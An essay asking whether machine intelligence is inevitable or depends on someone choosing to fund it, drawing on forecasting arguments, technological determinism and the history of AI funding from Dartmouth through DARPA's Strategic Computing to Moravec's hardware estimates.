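# Is machine intelligence inevitable, or a project someone must choose to pay for?

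## What it means to call machine intelligence inevitable

Machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers and companies more often call it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and define it in several ways. Governments began to pay for research towards it in the 1950s, and private companies now pay for most of that work. Some forecasters say machine intelligence will come whatever anyone decides. Others say it is an uphill project, meaning one that will happen only if someone keeps choosing to pay for it.

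Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a blunt version of the first claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs. They say humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The AI they call inevitable would fully substitute for human labour, including physical work such as cleaning rooms as well as intellectual work.

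*Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a forum post from about late 2021, states the second claim in one line: "By default, there is no progress." A steelman is the strongest case for a view one rejects, and the post's author thought AGI almost inevitable within a decade or two. In this steelman, a field advances only when dedicated people with enough free time work on it, so halving all AI funding might delay AGI from 2030 to 2060. The post offers those years as an illustration and doesn't derive them.

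The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Barnett and colleagues grant that people can delay a technology, and hardly anyone who stresses funding denies that enough money might produce machine intelligence. They disagree about whether a delay could last for as long as people chose to maintain it.

### Four questions under one word

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four separate questions as one: whether machine intelligence is possible, whether anyone would pay for it, whether anyone could stop it, and who would bear the cost.

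People still dispute whether machine intelligence is even possible. The essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system one would have to model to produce it. The usual reply is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. According to the essay, this reply establishes nothing. Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't establish what such a machine would cost, and a machine can be possible in principle for centuries before anyone can afford a useful one.

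In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) notes that Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained an expensive toy. Useful steam power needed large iron cylinders, cast with tolerable accuracy, and therefore a metalworking industry. Heilbroner also describes a workable technique that failed at first for lack of government interest or market demand. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then, independently, in England, but the system took root in neither country. It succeeded in America, which had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions.

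If nobody wants to pay for machine intelligence, it won't be built, and no one has to prevent it. Deliberately stopping someone who does want to pay takes a second party with the power to do so, such as a government with a licensing law or several governments with a treaty. A war could also stop them, without anyone intending it. A defeater is anything that keeps people from building machine intelligence even though it is possible, so a lack of will and a catastrophe both count. Whether a defeater will prevent machine intelligence is a separate question from who would end up worse off.

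### Some day, by a date, if, and regardless

The word "inevitable" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means only that something will happen some day, which is true of a great many things, so Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) suggests attaching a number of years to the word.

Adding a deadline to the question can change the answer completely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives its estimate for 2043 in its title, yet it calls AGI itself possible and likely, and cites this as the reason its authors are investing their careers in AI. The paper considers AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less, so a machine that did the work at ten times a person's wage would fail its test, though it would pass a test of ability alone. Published forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of this kind.

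Strictly, machine intelligence is inevitable by a given year if it will exist by then whatever people realistically choose to do. This is a stronger claim than saying it is very likely. A city will almost certainly collect its rubbish next week, but only because it pays crews to do it. Similarly, a forecaster may be 95 percent sure of machine intelligence by 2050 because she is sure that companies will keep paying for it. Her forecast then depends on what companies choose, and gives no reason to think machine intelligence would arrive if they chose otherwise.

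Many forecasts are conditional, meaning that they hold only if something else continues, such as rising investment. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide people who expect AI to transform society into "weak" transformationalists, who attach such conditions to their forecasts, and "strong" ones, who don't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an example of the weak position, wrote in 2009 that a "posthuman" future required current technological trends to continue and superintelligence to prove feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. On the strong side, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge maintained in 1983 that one could be surer of the coming transformation than of the technical process behind it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later called it our "destiny". Fisher and Severini conclude that the strong position requires a formidable amount of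 argument. Its defenders have to rule out every way in which people might behave differently.

A writer can also imply this unconditional sense through the way they tell a story. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to the paper, Altman divides history into named ages and makes AGI the next in the series, which leaves out recent investment decisions. Amodei describes a destination towards which humanity "was already headed". An analysis of rhetoric cannot show that the two men are wrong about what will happen, but it does show that two people who decide how to spend a great deal of the money oddly give such decisions little role in the future they describe.

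The Mechanize essay is a clear example of sliding from "some day" to "soon". It cites cases of people reaching the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on opposite sides of the Atlantic, both discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. These cases support the idea that people tend to discover what can be discovered, so Barnett and colleagues speak of the "long-run" and give no year for full automation. Yet they also say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

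That choice makes sense only if the others would start soon. If they would take eighty years, a company that hastens the change decides whether people now alive will experience it. The essay's closest thing to evidence about timing is its remark that enough computing power to train GPT-4, released in 2023, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. One short gap, in a period when investors were eager, isn't enough to support a general claim about speed. Barnett and colleagues also argue for hurrying because automation would bring medical cures and great wealth. That may be a good reason to want automation, but it isn't evidence that automation is coming.

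### Three likely steps make an even chance

A single probability for "built by year T" hides the separate questions inside it. The chain rule of probability pulls them apart:

P(built by T) = P(feasible at some cost) × P(someone pays, given that) × P(nobody stops it, given both)

"Feasible at some cost" means that a research and construction programme with enough money would succeed by T. "Someone pays" means that one or more governments or companies spend what the programme needs. "Nobody stops it" means that neither a ban nor a disaster such as war halts the work.

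As an invented example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.9 that machine intelligence is feasible, 0.8 that someone will pay for it and 0.7 that nothing will stop it. She thinks each step is likely, but the product is 0.504, so the overall odds are about even. To reach 0.95 overall with three equal factors, each would have to be about 0.983.

The second and third numbers are conditional probabilities, so it would be a mistake to estimate all three separately and multiply them. If machine intelligence is feasible, its cruder predecessors may well already earn money, which could make someone more likely to pay for it than an estimate that doesn't assume feasibility would suggest.

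Whether anyone pays for machine intelligence also depends on how many parties could afford it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten possible funders each have a 20 percent chance of paying, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The argument that "if we don't, somebody else will" relies on this arithmetic. With only two possible funders, the chance falls to 36 percent. If all the funders follow the same investors, so that either all of them pay or none do, it is 20 percent however many there are. Anyone who makes the argument therefore needs to show how many possible funders there are and how independently they decide.

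Machine intelligence is more likely to be built by a later date, because methods improve, costs may fall, and a single success in any year would defeat a ban. If the factors for a later date are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, again invented, their product is about 0.91. So the same person can sensibly say that machine intelligence will very probably be built this century but probably not this decade.

The scheme also covers conditional forecasts. In the first example, setting the payment factor to 1 and leaving the others unchanged raises the answer from 50 to 63 percent. Two forecasters who publish those figures may agree about everything, with the higher figure simply assuming that investment continues. Inevitability in the strict sense is a harder standard to meet than a high value of the product, because the product averages over the things people might do. It requires the probability to stay near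 1 even if people take the most hostile course realistically open to them.

### Technological determinism

Anyone who calls machine intelligence inevitable needs to explain why human choices matter so little. The usual explanation is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that human choices do little to change its course. Scholars also use the term for a related thesis, that technology determines the shape of society. This thesis goes back to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist.

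Heilbroner considered both theses. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reprinted Heilbroner's article and credited it with renewing the debate among historians of technology. On the first thesis, Heilbroner believed that technology develops in a fixed sequence, so no society gets to the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or to nuclear power without electricity. As evidence he cited simultaneous inventions, the absence of sudden leaps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700) and the impression that technical progress is predictable in outline. He admitted that some past predictions had been ludicrous, but he thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He attributed the sequence to two constraints. People can build only what their stock of knowledge allows and what their industries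 have the skill, specialisation and capital to make.

Heilbroner called his evidence only suggestive and denied that anyone could predict when future discoveries would be made. He also limited the sequence to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". For machine intelligence, that interest is in dispute. He described invention as a social activity that some societies pursue and others don't, and said that rewards and policy influence its direction. On the second thesis, about the effect of machines on society, he recommended a "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences social arrangements but doesn't determine them. His article therefore gives some support to the idea that technologies arrive in a certain order, but not to predictions of when they will arrive.

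Heilbroner had no mechanism that would push unwilling societies along the path. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed one. He explained it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. At first, nobody has to adopt a new technology. Then one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength. Rivals must adopt it too or lose resources to that group, and after enough rounds the surviving ways of life are those that use the technology. Individuals choose freely at every step, but military and economic competition determines which ways of life survive. Dafoe thinks this explains why historians who study events closely find people and decisions, while those who study centuries find trends.

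Dafoe's main case is Japan. He told 80,000 Hours that the Tokugawa rulers gathered everyone who knew how to make firearms in one place and paid them to stop, until the country had lost the skill. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 an American squadron of steamships under Commodore Perry arrived, demonstrated its cannons and demanded trade, and within decades Japan had industrialised. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice was real but could last only until stronger outsiders forced it to change. The case is also inconvenient for forecasters, because an island society refused a decisive military technology for two centuries, much longer than most forecasts of machine intelligence look ahead.

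The mechanism also has a gap at its start. Competition explains why others follow the first adopter, but a technology that nobody has built has no first adopter. Dafoe would presumably reply that governments and firms can act on a threat before it arrives, which he compares to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel so as not to learn from crashes. That seems right, but the competitive pressure then depends on expectations, which can change. Fisher and Severini add that believing a transformation is coming creates pressure to get there first. If so, people who predict machine intelligence help to raise the money for it, so the money is poor evidence that machine intelligence would have come without them.

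Dafoe also notes that researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, long before it had much effect, because computing was too expensive. He argues that once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody will find the breakthrough, so its date acquires a "seeming inevitability" within a certain window. This argument is persuasive for ideas that a student can try out, but much less so for systems that only a large company can afford to train, as the forum author already said of the leading systems in 2021.

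### Who pays and who bears the cost

Projects often impose external costs, which are losses to people who took no part in the decision and aren't compensated. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $10 billion on an AI system and earns $12 billion from it, while people outside the company suffer $5 billion of uncompensated losses. The company gains $2 billion, so it will go ahead, but society as a whole is worse off unless customers or others gain at least $3 billion.

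In the three-factor scheme, losses of this sort barely affect the probability that someone pays, because the payer doesn't feel them. They affect the probability that someone stops the project only if the people who lose can organise, vote or sue. A technology can therefore spread while it makes most people's lives worse. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread even though the evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell for a long time after the agricultural revolution.

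The categories sometimes overlap. Taxpayers fund a state programme that few of them would have chosen, and they may also suffer its side effects. Stopping a technology has downsides too. The Tokugawa government paid its gunsmiths to stay idle, and if AI would bring the medical cures that Barnett and colleagues expect, a ban would harm patients who had no say in it.

Claims of inevitability tend to obscure who is responsible for when a technology arrives. In a reply to Mechanize, the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and philosophy, objects that the company uses inevitability to argue that nobody is at fault for accelerating a technology with harmful effects. The objection holds even if the determinists are right. A company that brings a technology forward by ten years is responsible for what people lose to it in those ten years, and for whether the company compensated them.

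## 1956 to 1993: governments pay for new machines and new languages

A private charity provided the first money for artificial intelligence as a named field. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a summer workshop for about ten researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They wanted to pursue the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation gave them $7,500, and the workshop took place in 1956.

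Governments soon paid far more. In 1963 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) granted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for Project MAC, which developed shared computing and also supported Minsky's AI group. ARPA went on to pay about $3 million a year into the 1970s. The Good Science Project, which writes about how to fund research, says in a history of the agency's later AI work that ARPA's computing office took a broad view of military usefulness in the 1960s. The office's directors looked for work that would benefit the country and also be of some use to the armed forces.

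Some of the researchers expected to finish quickly. Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but warns that later writers exaggerate the hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and Minsky denied having said it.

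Translation was the first field to lose its funding. US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation by 1966, when an advisory committee called ALPAC reported on it. The committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was expected soon. According to the AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a similarly damaging report on AI in Britain, and the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. ARPA reduced its AI funding at about the same time, after Congress had told it, through the Mansfield Amendment, to fund research with a military mission.

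These cuts are good evidence that particular lines of AI research depended on someone choosing to pay for them, but weaker evidence that the whole field did. The historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson, also quoted by Muehlhauser, thinks the promise of applications kept overall funding steady, and he calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Neural network research suffered most. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and research money for the field soon fell to almost nothing. Neural networks succeeded only later, with graphics chips and private money.

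By the 1970s researchers had become more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years. If he was right about the order, a government that funded a large project first would waste most of its money.

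### I. J. Good's date and price

The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good was one of the few people in this period to say what machine intelligence would cost. In a 1959 report he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half (about 13 to 30 years), if people built one within the next century at all. He imagined that a machine costing $100 million might be good enough to design better ones, after which science would advance explosively.

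In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years later, Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser gives Good's estimate of the cost as 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars. That is about $500 million, with a range from about $50 million to $5 billion, which Good thought "cheap at the price".

He put the figure so high because the human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He also thought it might be an overestimate, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate that machine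 and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

Good believed that better programming of ordinary computers might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build machines with partly random networks, like those in the brain, and train them by reward. Shannon had similarly suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer from any in existence. He expected the components to be ready within a decade, but thought the design might be very difficult to invent.

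Good (1966) returned to the subject in a longer paper, finished in 1964 and usually dated to 1965. It is about an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, which is a higher standard than machine intelligence. Good expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network, and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it in the twentieth century. He expected it to be very expensive, so he asked what it would be worth. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, though he wasn't sure whether the value would be positive or negative.

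Taken at face value, those numbers would justify spending $500 million on a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of success. An argument that would justify almost any project can't help a government choose between them. Good also counted the value to the whole world, of which any one ministry or company could expect to collect only a small fraction. By 1970 he had moved his estimated date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

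### Japan bets on logic

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran it from 1982 to 1992 and spent a little over 50 billion yen on it, roughly $400 million at early-1990s exchange rates. Engineers usually sorted earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. The Japanese planners wanted the fifth to be distinguished by its ability to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and they planned to design its programming language and hardware together for that purpose.

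The language came from logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules instead of listing the steps the computer must carry out. The computer then searches for an answer that follows from those facts and rules. For example, a program might state that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chie's parent, and that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. A user asks who Chie's grandparent is. The computer matches the question to the rule and replaces it with two smaller questions, who Chie's parent is and who that person's parent is. It finds Ben, then Aiko. Each step is a logical inference, and the project's engineers measured their machines in inferences per second.

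Logic programs looked ideal for parallel computers, which have many processors working at once. Different processors can try different rules for answering a question, or work on the smaller questions within it. In the example, though, both smaller questions involve Ben, so the processors have to keep exchanging results. The engineers reduced this difficulty by giving up automatic search. In the language they adopted for the parallel machines, the computer uses the first suitable rule it finds and discards the others. Programmers who wanted to explore several possibilities had to write the search themselves, which removed much of what had made logic programming attractive.

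Parallel hardware also helps little when a search branches. If each step offers ten possibilities, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. Faster inference therefore couldn't make up for not knowing which possibilities were worth exploring.

Japanese electronics companies built five prototypes of the parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors. They ran an operating system written in the new language, and researchers used them to prove theorems, compare genetic sequences and reason about legal cases. But the companies did not turn the machines into successful products, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free. *ARPA and SCI*, a long review essay on the American response, reports that most Western evaluations call the project a failure, or at least an unproductive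 investment. The essay also points out that the project was partly meant to make computers handle Japanese better.

The Japanese project had a large effect on other countries' budgets. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Britain used the Alvey programme, which had about £350 million of public and private money, to restore funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. DARPA cited the Japanese threat when it asked Congress for a programme of its own. Rivalry can make several governments pay for a technology, as Dafoe's theory of competition predicts, but here they were reacting to an announcement. Some supporters of the American programme later conceded that the Japanese were already on the wrong track when the United States responded. The episode weakens the argument that somebody else will always pay, since these governments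 did not decide independently.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The two historians never got complete access to the agency's records. When they asked DARPA staff to name one programme document they could take at face value, the staff couldn't think of any. That is a reason to give more weight to machines that people used than to milestones that DARPA announced.

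Robert Kahn, the director of DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Facilities for making chips formed the base. Faster computers would use the chips, AI software would run on the computers, and military applications would use the software. Kahn wanted to advance the lower layers and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, didn't think he could sell Congress a "technology base", so he promised three applications with deadlines: an assistant for fighter pilots, a planning system for naval commanders and a self-driving vehicle. All the layers had to advance together, and work on the applications started before the technology they needed existed.

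The chip-making service, MOSIS, was a clear success. Researchers and students emailed their designs to MOSIS, which combined them into shared production runs and returned a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. At its peak in 1989, it handled 1,880 projects. Designers used it for early graphics hardware and for some of the simplified processors that later became common. DARPA also paid for chips made from gallium arsenide, which should have run faster than silicon and resisted radiation better, but they were only ever used in a small niche.

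The best-known computer was the Connection Machine, which used thousands of very simple processors. Its maker, Thinking Machines, depended heavily on the state. In a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book, *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic notes that 90 percent of the company's massively parallel computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. But DARPA's researchers had shown that people could build, program and sell computers with thousands of processors, and parallel computing continued after both the company and the programme had ended.

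**AI software.** Strategic Computing relied mainly on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A rule might be "if the fuel pressure is low and the pump is running, suspect a stuck valve". Companies were already paying for such systems, and by 1986 one that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second, and a general-purpose version that all three applications could share.

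The speed target was a hardware problem, but people had to collect the rules. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. A billion-dollar programme could have paid for that work, but nobody had a method for keeping so many rules consistent and intelligible. DARPA hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build general expert systems, but four years into the programme it was preparing to end their contracts. *ARPA and SCI* quotes Roland and Shiman's judgement that the task was impossible at the existing level of understanding. Contractors went back to writing separate software for each use.

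Speech recognition did much better. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. Some of the successful systems used statistical models of speech, which depended less on rules written by experts.

### The pilot, the admiral and the vehicle

DARPA and the Air Force started building the Pilot's Associate in 1986. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft, and both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter. Five expert systems were to handle mission plans, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot.

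Lockheed demonstrated a version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The engineers expected computers to become fast enough by the early 1990s, and according to the Good Science Project, hardware did improve about as quickly as they had hoped. But the five expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and the software couldn't reliably recognise an aircraft's manoeuvre and predict where it would lead. By 1991 it was clear that the system would not go into service. Two of the Air Force officers in charge wrote that the design had often needed technology that didn't exist.

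The naval project, Battle Management, had an easier task and a more committed customer. Experts could write down most of the relevant knowledge, and the data arrived in a form a computer could use. The developers installed a test system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and gave it the same data the staff received, but kept it isolated from real operations. Officers used it and reported what was wrong. By 1987 it could cut some planning from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, and the Navy put its first expert system to work monitoring ships in the Pacific.

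The Autonomous Land Vehicle had neither advantage. It had to find its way with cameras, and DARPA estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, about 250 to 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that ordinary machines managed. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what the vehicle might achieve and by when. He thought their answers too cautious and, as he later put it, "sort of added twenty percent". DARPA intended the vehicle for the Army, which hadn't asked for one and didn't commit money to its early development.

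On the test track in Colorado, the vision system worked on some days and failed on others. Tree shadows, road repairs, dirt from other vehicles on the tarmac and low autumn sun on polished pebbles could all make it fail. When the engineers added a camera that could turn with the road, the eight-ton vehicle veered back and forth until it ran off the road. The contractor, Martin Marietta, was under pressure to give impressive demonstrations, so it concentrated on whatever the next one required. Another company, ADS, wrote an obstacle-avoidance method that worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park.

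DART, a planning tool that also came out of the programme, may have repaid the programme's cost. The US military used it to organise supplies for the Gulf War of 1991, and Roland and Shiman report that it saved more money than all of Strategic Computing had cost. Victor Reis, who directed DARPA during the war, claimed that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment within months, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. *ARPA and SCI* adds that such a saving might equally show how wasteful military planning had been. DART was a useful scheduling tool, but nobody considered it machine intelligence.

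### Why the market for Lisp machines collapsed

Many of these projects began on Lisp machines, computers sold especially for AI. McCarthy had designed the programming language Lisp in the late 1950s. It handles symbols and lists as easily as other languages handle numbers, which suited programs that reasoned with rules. Lisp programs were slow on ordinary computers, which had to check the type of each piece of data as the program ran, and find and reuse memory the program no longer needed. Lisp machines had hardware that did this work. Two companies that grew out of research at MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold the machines for tens of thousands of dollars each. In 1983 DARPA also approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to put a Lisp processor on a single chip, on condition that the company spent $6 million of its own on software.

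Makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun, sold far more machines than Lisp machine makers did, so they could spread the cost of designing better chips over more sales. Programmers also learned to compile Lisp efficiently for ordinary processors. If a Lisp machine started out five times as fast as a workstation at the same price, and workstations doubled in speed every two years, the Lisp machine would lose its lead in less than five years unless it also improved. Lisp machine makers could stay ahead only by designing new processors just as often, and they had to recover the cost from a few thousand customers.

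Companies that bought expert systems usually wanted to run them on computers they already owned, so software firms rewrote their products in languages other than Lisp. The Pilot's Associate engineers also started with Lisp, using machines from Symbolics and Sun, but had rewritten programs in faster languages by the November 1989 demonstration. Demand for expert systems was also falling short of expectations. Sales of Lisp machines collapsed around 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

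So cheaper general-purpose computing destroyed the market for special AI hardware without producing machine intelligence. *ARPA and SCI* describes using a simulated Lisp machine decades later and being impressed by its operating system and programming tools, but much less so by the AI methods of the time. Muehlhauser reports that in 1984, when the market was booming, Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, had similarly complained that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had merely made practical.

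### Too little money, or too early?

Strategic Computing ended without the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. One explanation is that the agency managed it badly. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, the engineer who had organised its early work, all left in 1985. Their successors changed its goals repeatedly, and DARPA tried at least eight management schemes. The managers of the Pilot's Associate had no authority over the people developing the components they needed. Alic, a reviewer for Issues in Science and Technology, thinks no one can know what would have happened if DARPA had kept to its original plan, and he calls it misleading to label the programme a failure. Its aims were too varied for a single verdict, and when he wrote in 2003, the armed forces had had little time to use its results.

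*ARPA and SCI* gives the opposite explanation, that the project would have failed anyway and bad management only disrupted it. It argues that good managers couldn't have made gallium arsenide replace silicon, or made a robot see with the methods and computers of the 1980s. It recommends that an agency such as DARPA "surf", moving quickly to exploit technologies that are nearly ready and abandoning those that aren't. Roland and Shiman started out sceptical of such technological determinism, but they also concluded that "the program went where the technology allowed".

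Under the same managers, the programme's work on chip-making, parallel computing, speech recognition and naval planning did well, while its work on general expert systems and computer vision didn't. This suggests that management wasn't decisive. A shortage of computing power can't alone explain the pattern either, because the computers that DARPA wanted for expert systems did arrive, and the expert systems couldn't make use of them. Expert systems lacked a method that improved with more computing power, and the land vehicle lacked both the method and the power.

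Good's central price estimate of $500 million in 1962 dollars comes to about $2 billion in late-1980s dollars, since American consumer prices roughly quadrupled in between. DARPA spent about half that on Strategic Computing, well within his tenfold margin of error. The comparison is loose because DARPA's money also went to chips and naval planning. Still, nothing in the results suggests that spending another billion dollars on expert systems would have produced what the first had not.

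It is harder to show that no amount of money would have been enough. *ARPA and SCI* uses neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton's explanation for why his approach had failed in earlier decades. In his account, computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some technical details wrong. If a suitable computer had cost $5 million in 1988 (an invented price), a thousand would have cost $5 billion. The United States had just spent more than $30 billion on the B-1B bomber, so a determined government could have afforded at least part of the missing computing power.

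But DARPA would have had to know that neural networks deserved the money, and most funders had given up on them after 1969. It would also have had to pay people to collect and label enormous amounts of data, then wait while researchers found their mistakes on machines few of them could use. Strategic Computing is therefore good evidence that money couldn't rescue rule-based AI, but much weaker evidence about what the same money would have done for neural networks, which DARPA hardly tried.

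In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), a second review of Roland and Shiman's book, published in Times Higher Education, the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years as Strategic Computing "with virtually no financial support". Bowen wonders what would have happened if the programme had supported networks instead of AI. It had largely ignored them, although Kahn had helped design the internet's basic protocols. According to *ARPA and SCI*, the manager of DARPA's network research deliberately kept his distance from the programme because he didn't need the money and feared attracting the attention of hostile politicians.

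The comparison is fair as a criticism of DARPA's priorities but less useful as a guide to what machine intelligence should cost. CERN, the publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva, paid Berners-Lee's salary, and the web ran on an internet that had grown out of DARPA's own network. The American government had been paying for that network since the 1960s, long before most people had any use for it.

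## 1993 to 2006: the argument from hardware trends and the objection from software

After DARPA closed Strategic Computing in 1993, the best-known forecasts of machine intelligence relied on the falling price of ordinary computers rather than on another such programme. People were buying computers for offices, games and science, and manufacturers were competing to make them faster, so the hardware for machine intelligence might become cheap without anyone funding it deliberately. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a brain does and when a cheap machine would match it. Ray Kurzweil argued that growth in computing leads to further growth, and Vernor Vinge argued that competition would defeat any attempt to stop machine intelligence.

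### From a retina to a $1,000 brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its job fairly well, and engineers had written robot-vision programs that did similar work, so he could use it to convert nerve tissue into computing power. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

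1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows only that the estimate isn't absurd. The estimate also depends on scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the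 retina's figure by only 1,000 and give an estimate a hundred times smaller.

An error of that size is less serious if computers keep improving exponentially. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or about ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Moravec reported that the doubling time had fallen from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months by the late 1990s. An AI researcher's computer in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS and needed to become 200,000 times as fast, which takes just under 18 doublings. That gives a date around 2016 if speed doubles every year, 2024 if it doubles every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubles every two years. Moravec predicted the 2020s, so his date didn't depend on the fastest rate.

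He was asking when the hardware would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass the brain within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to produce a single artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". The low price matters to the argument because if anyone with $1,000 can buy the hardware, somebody almost certainly will, and the forecaster hardly needs to think about governments or investors.

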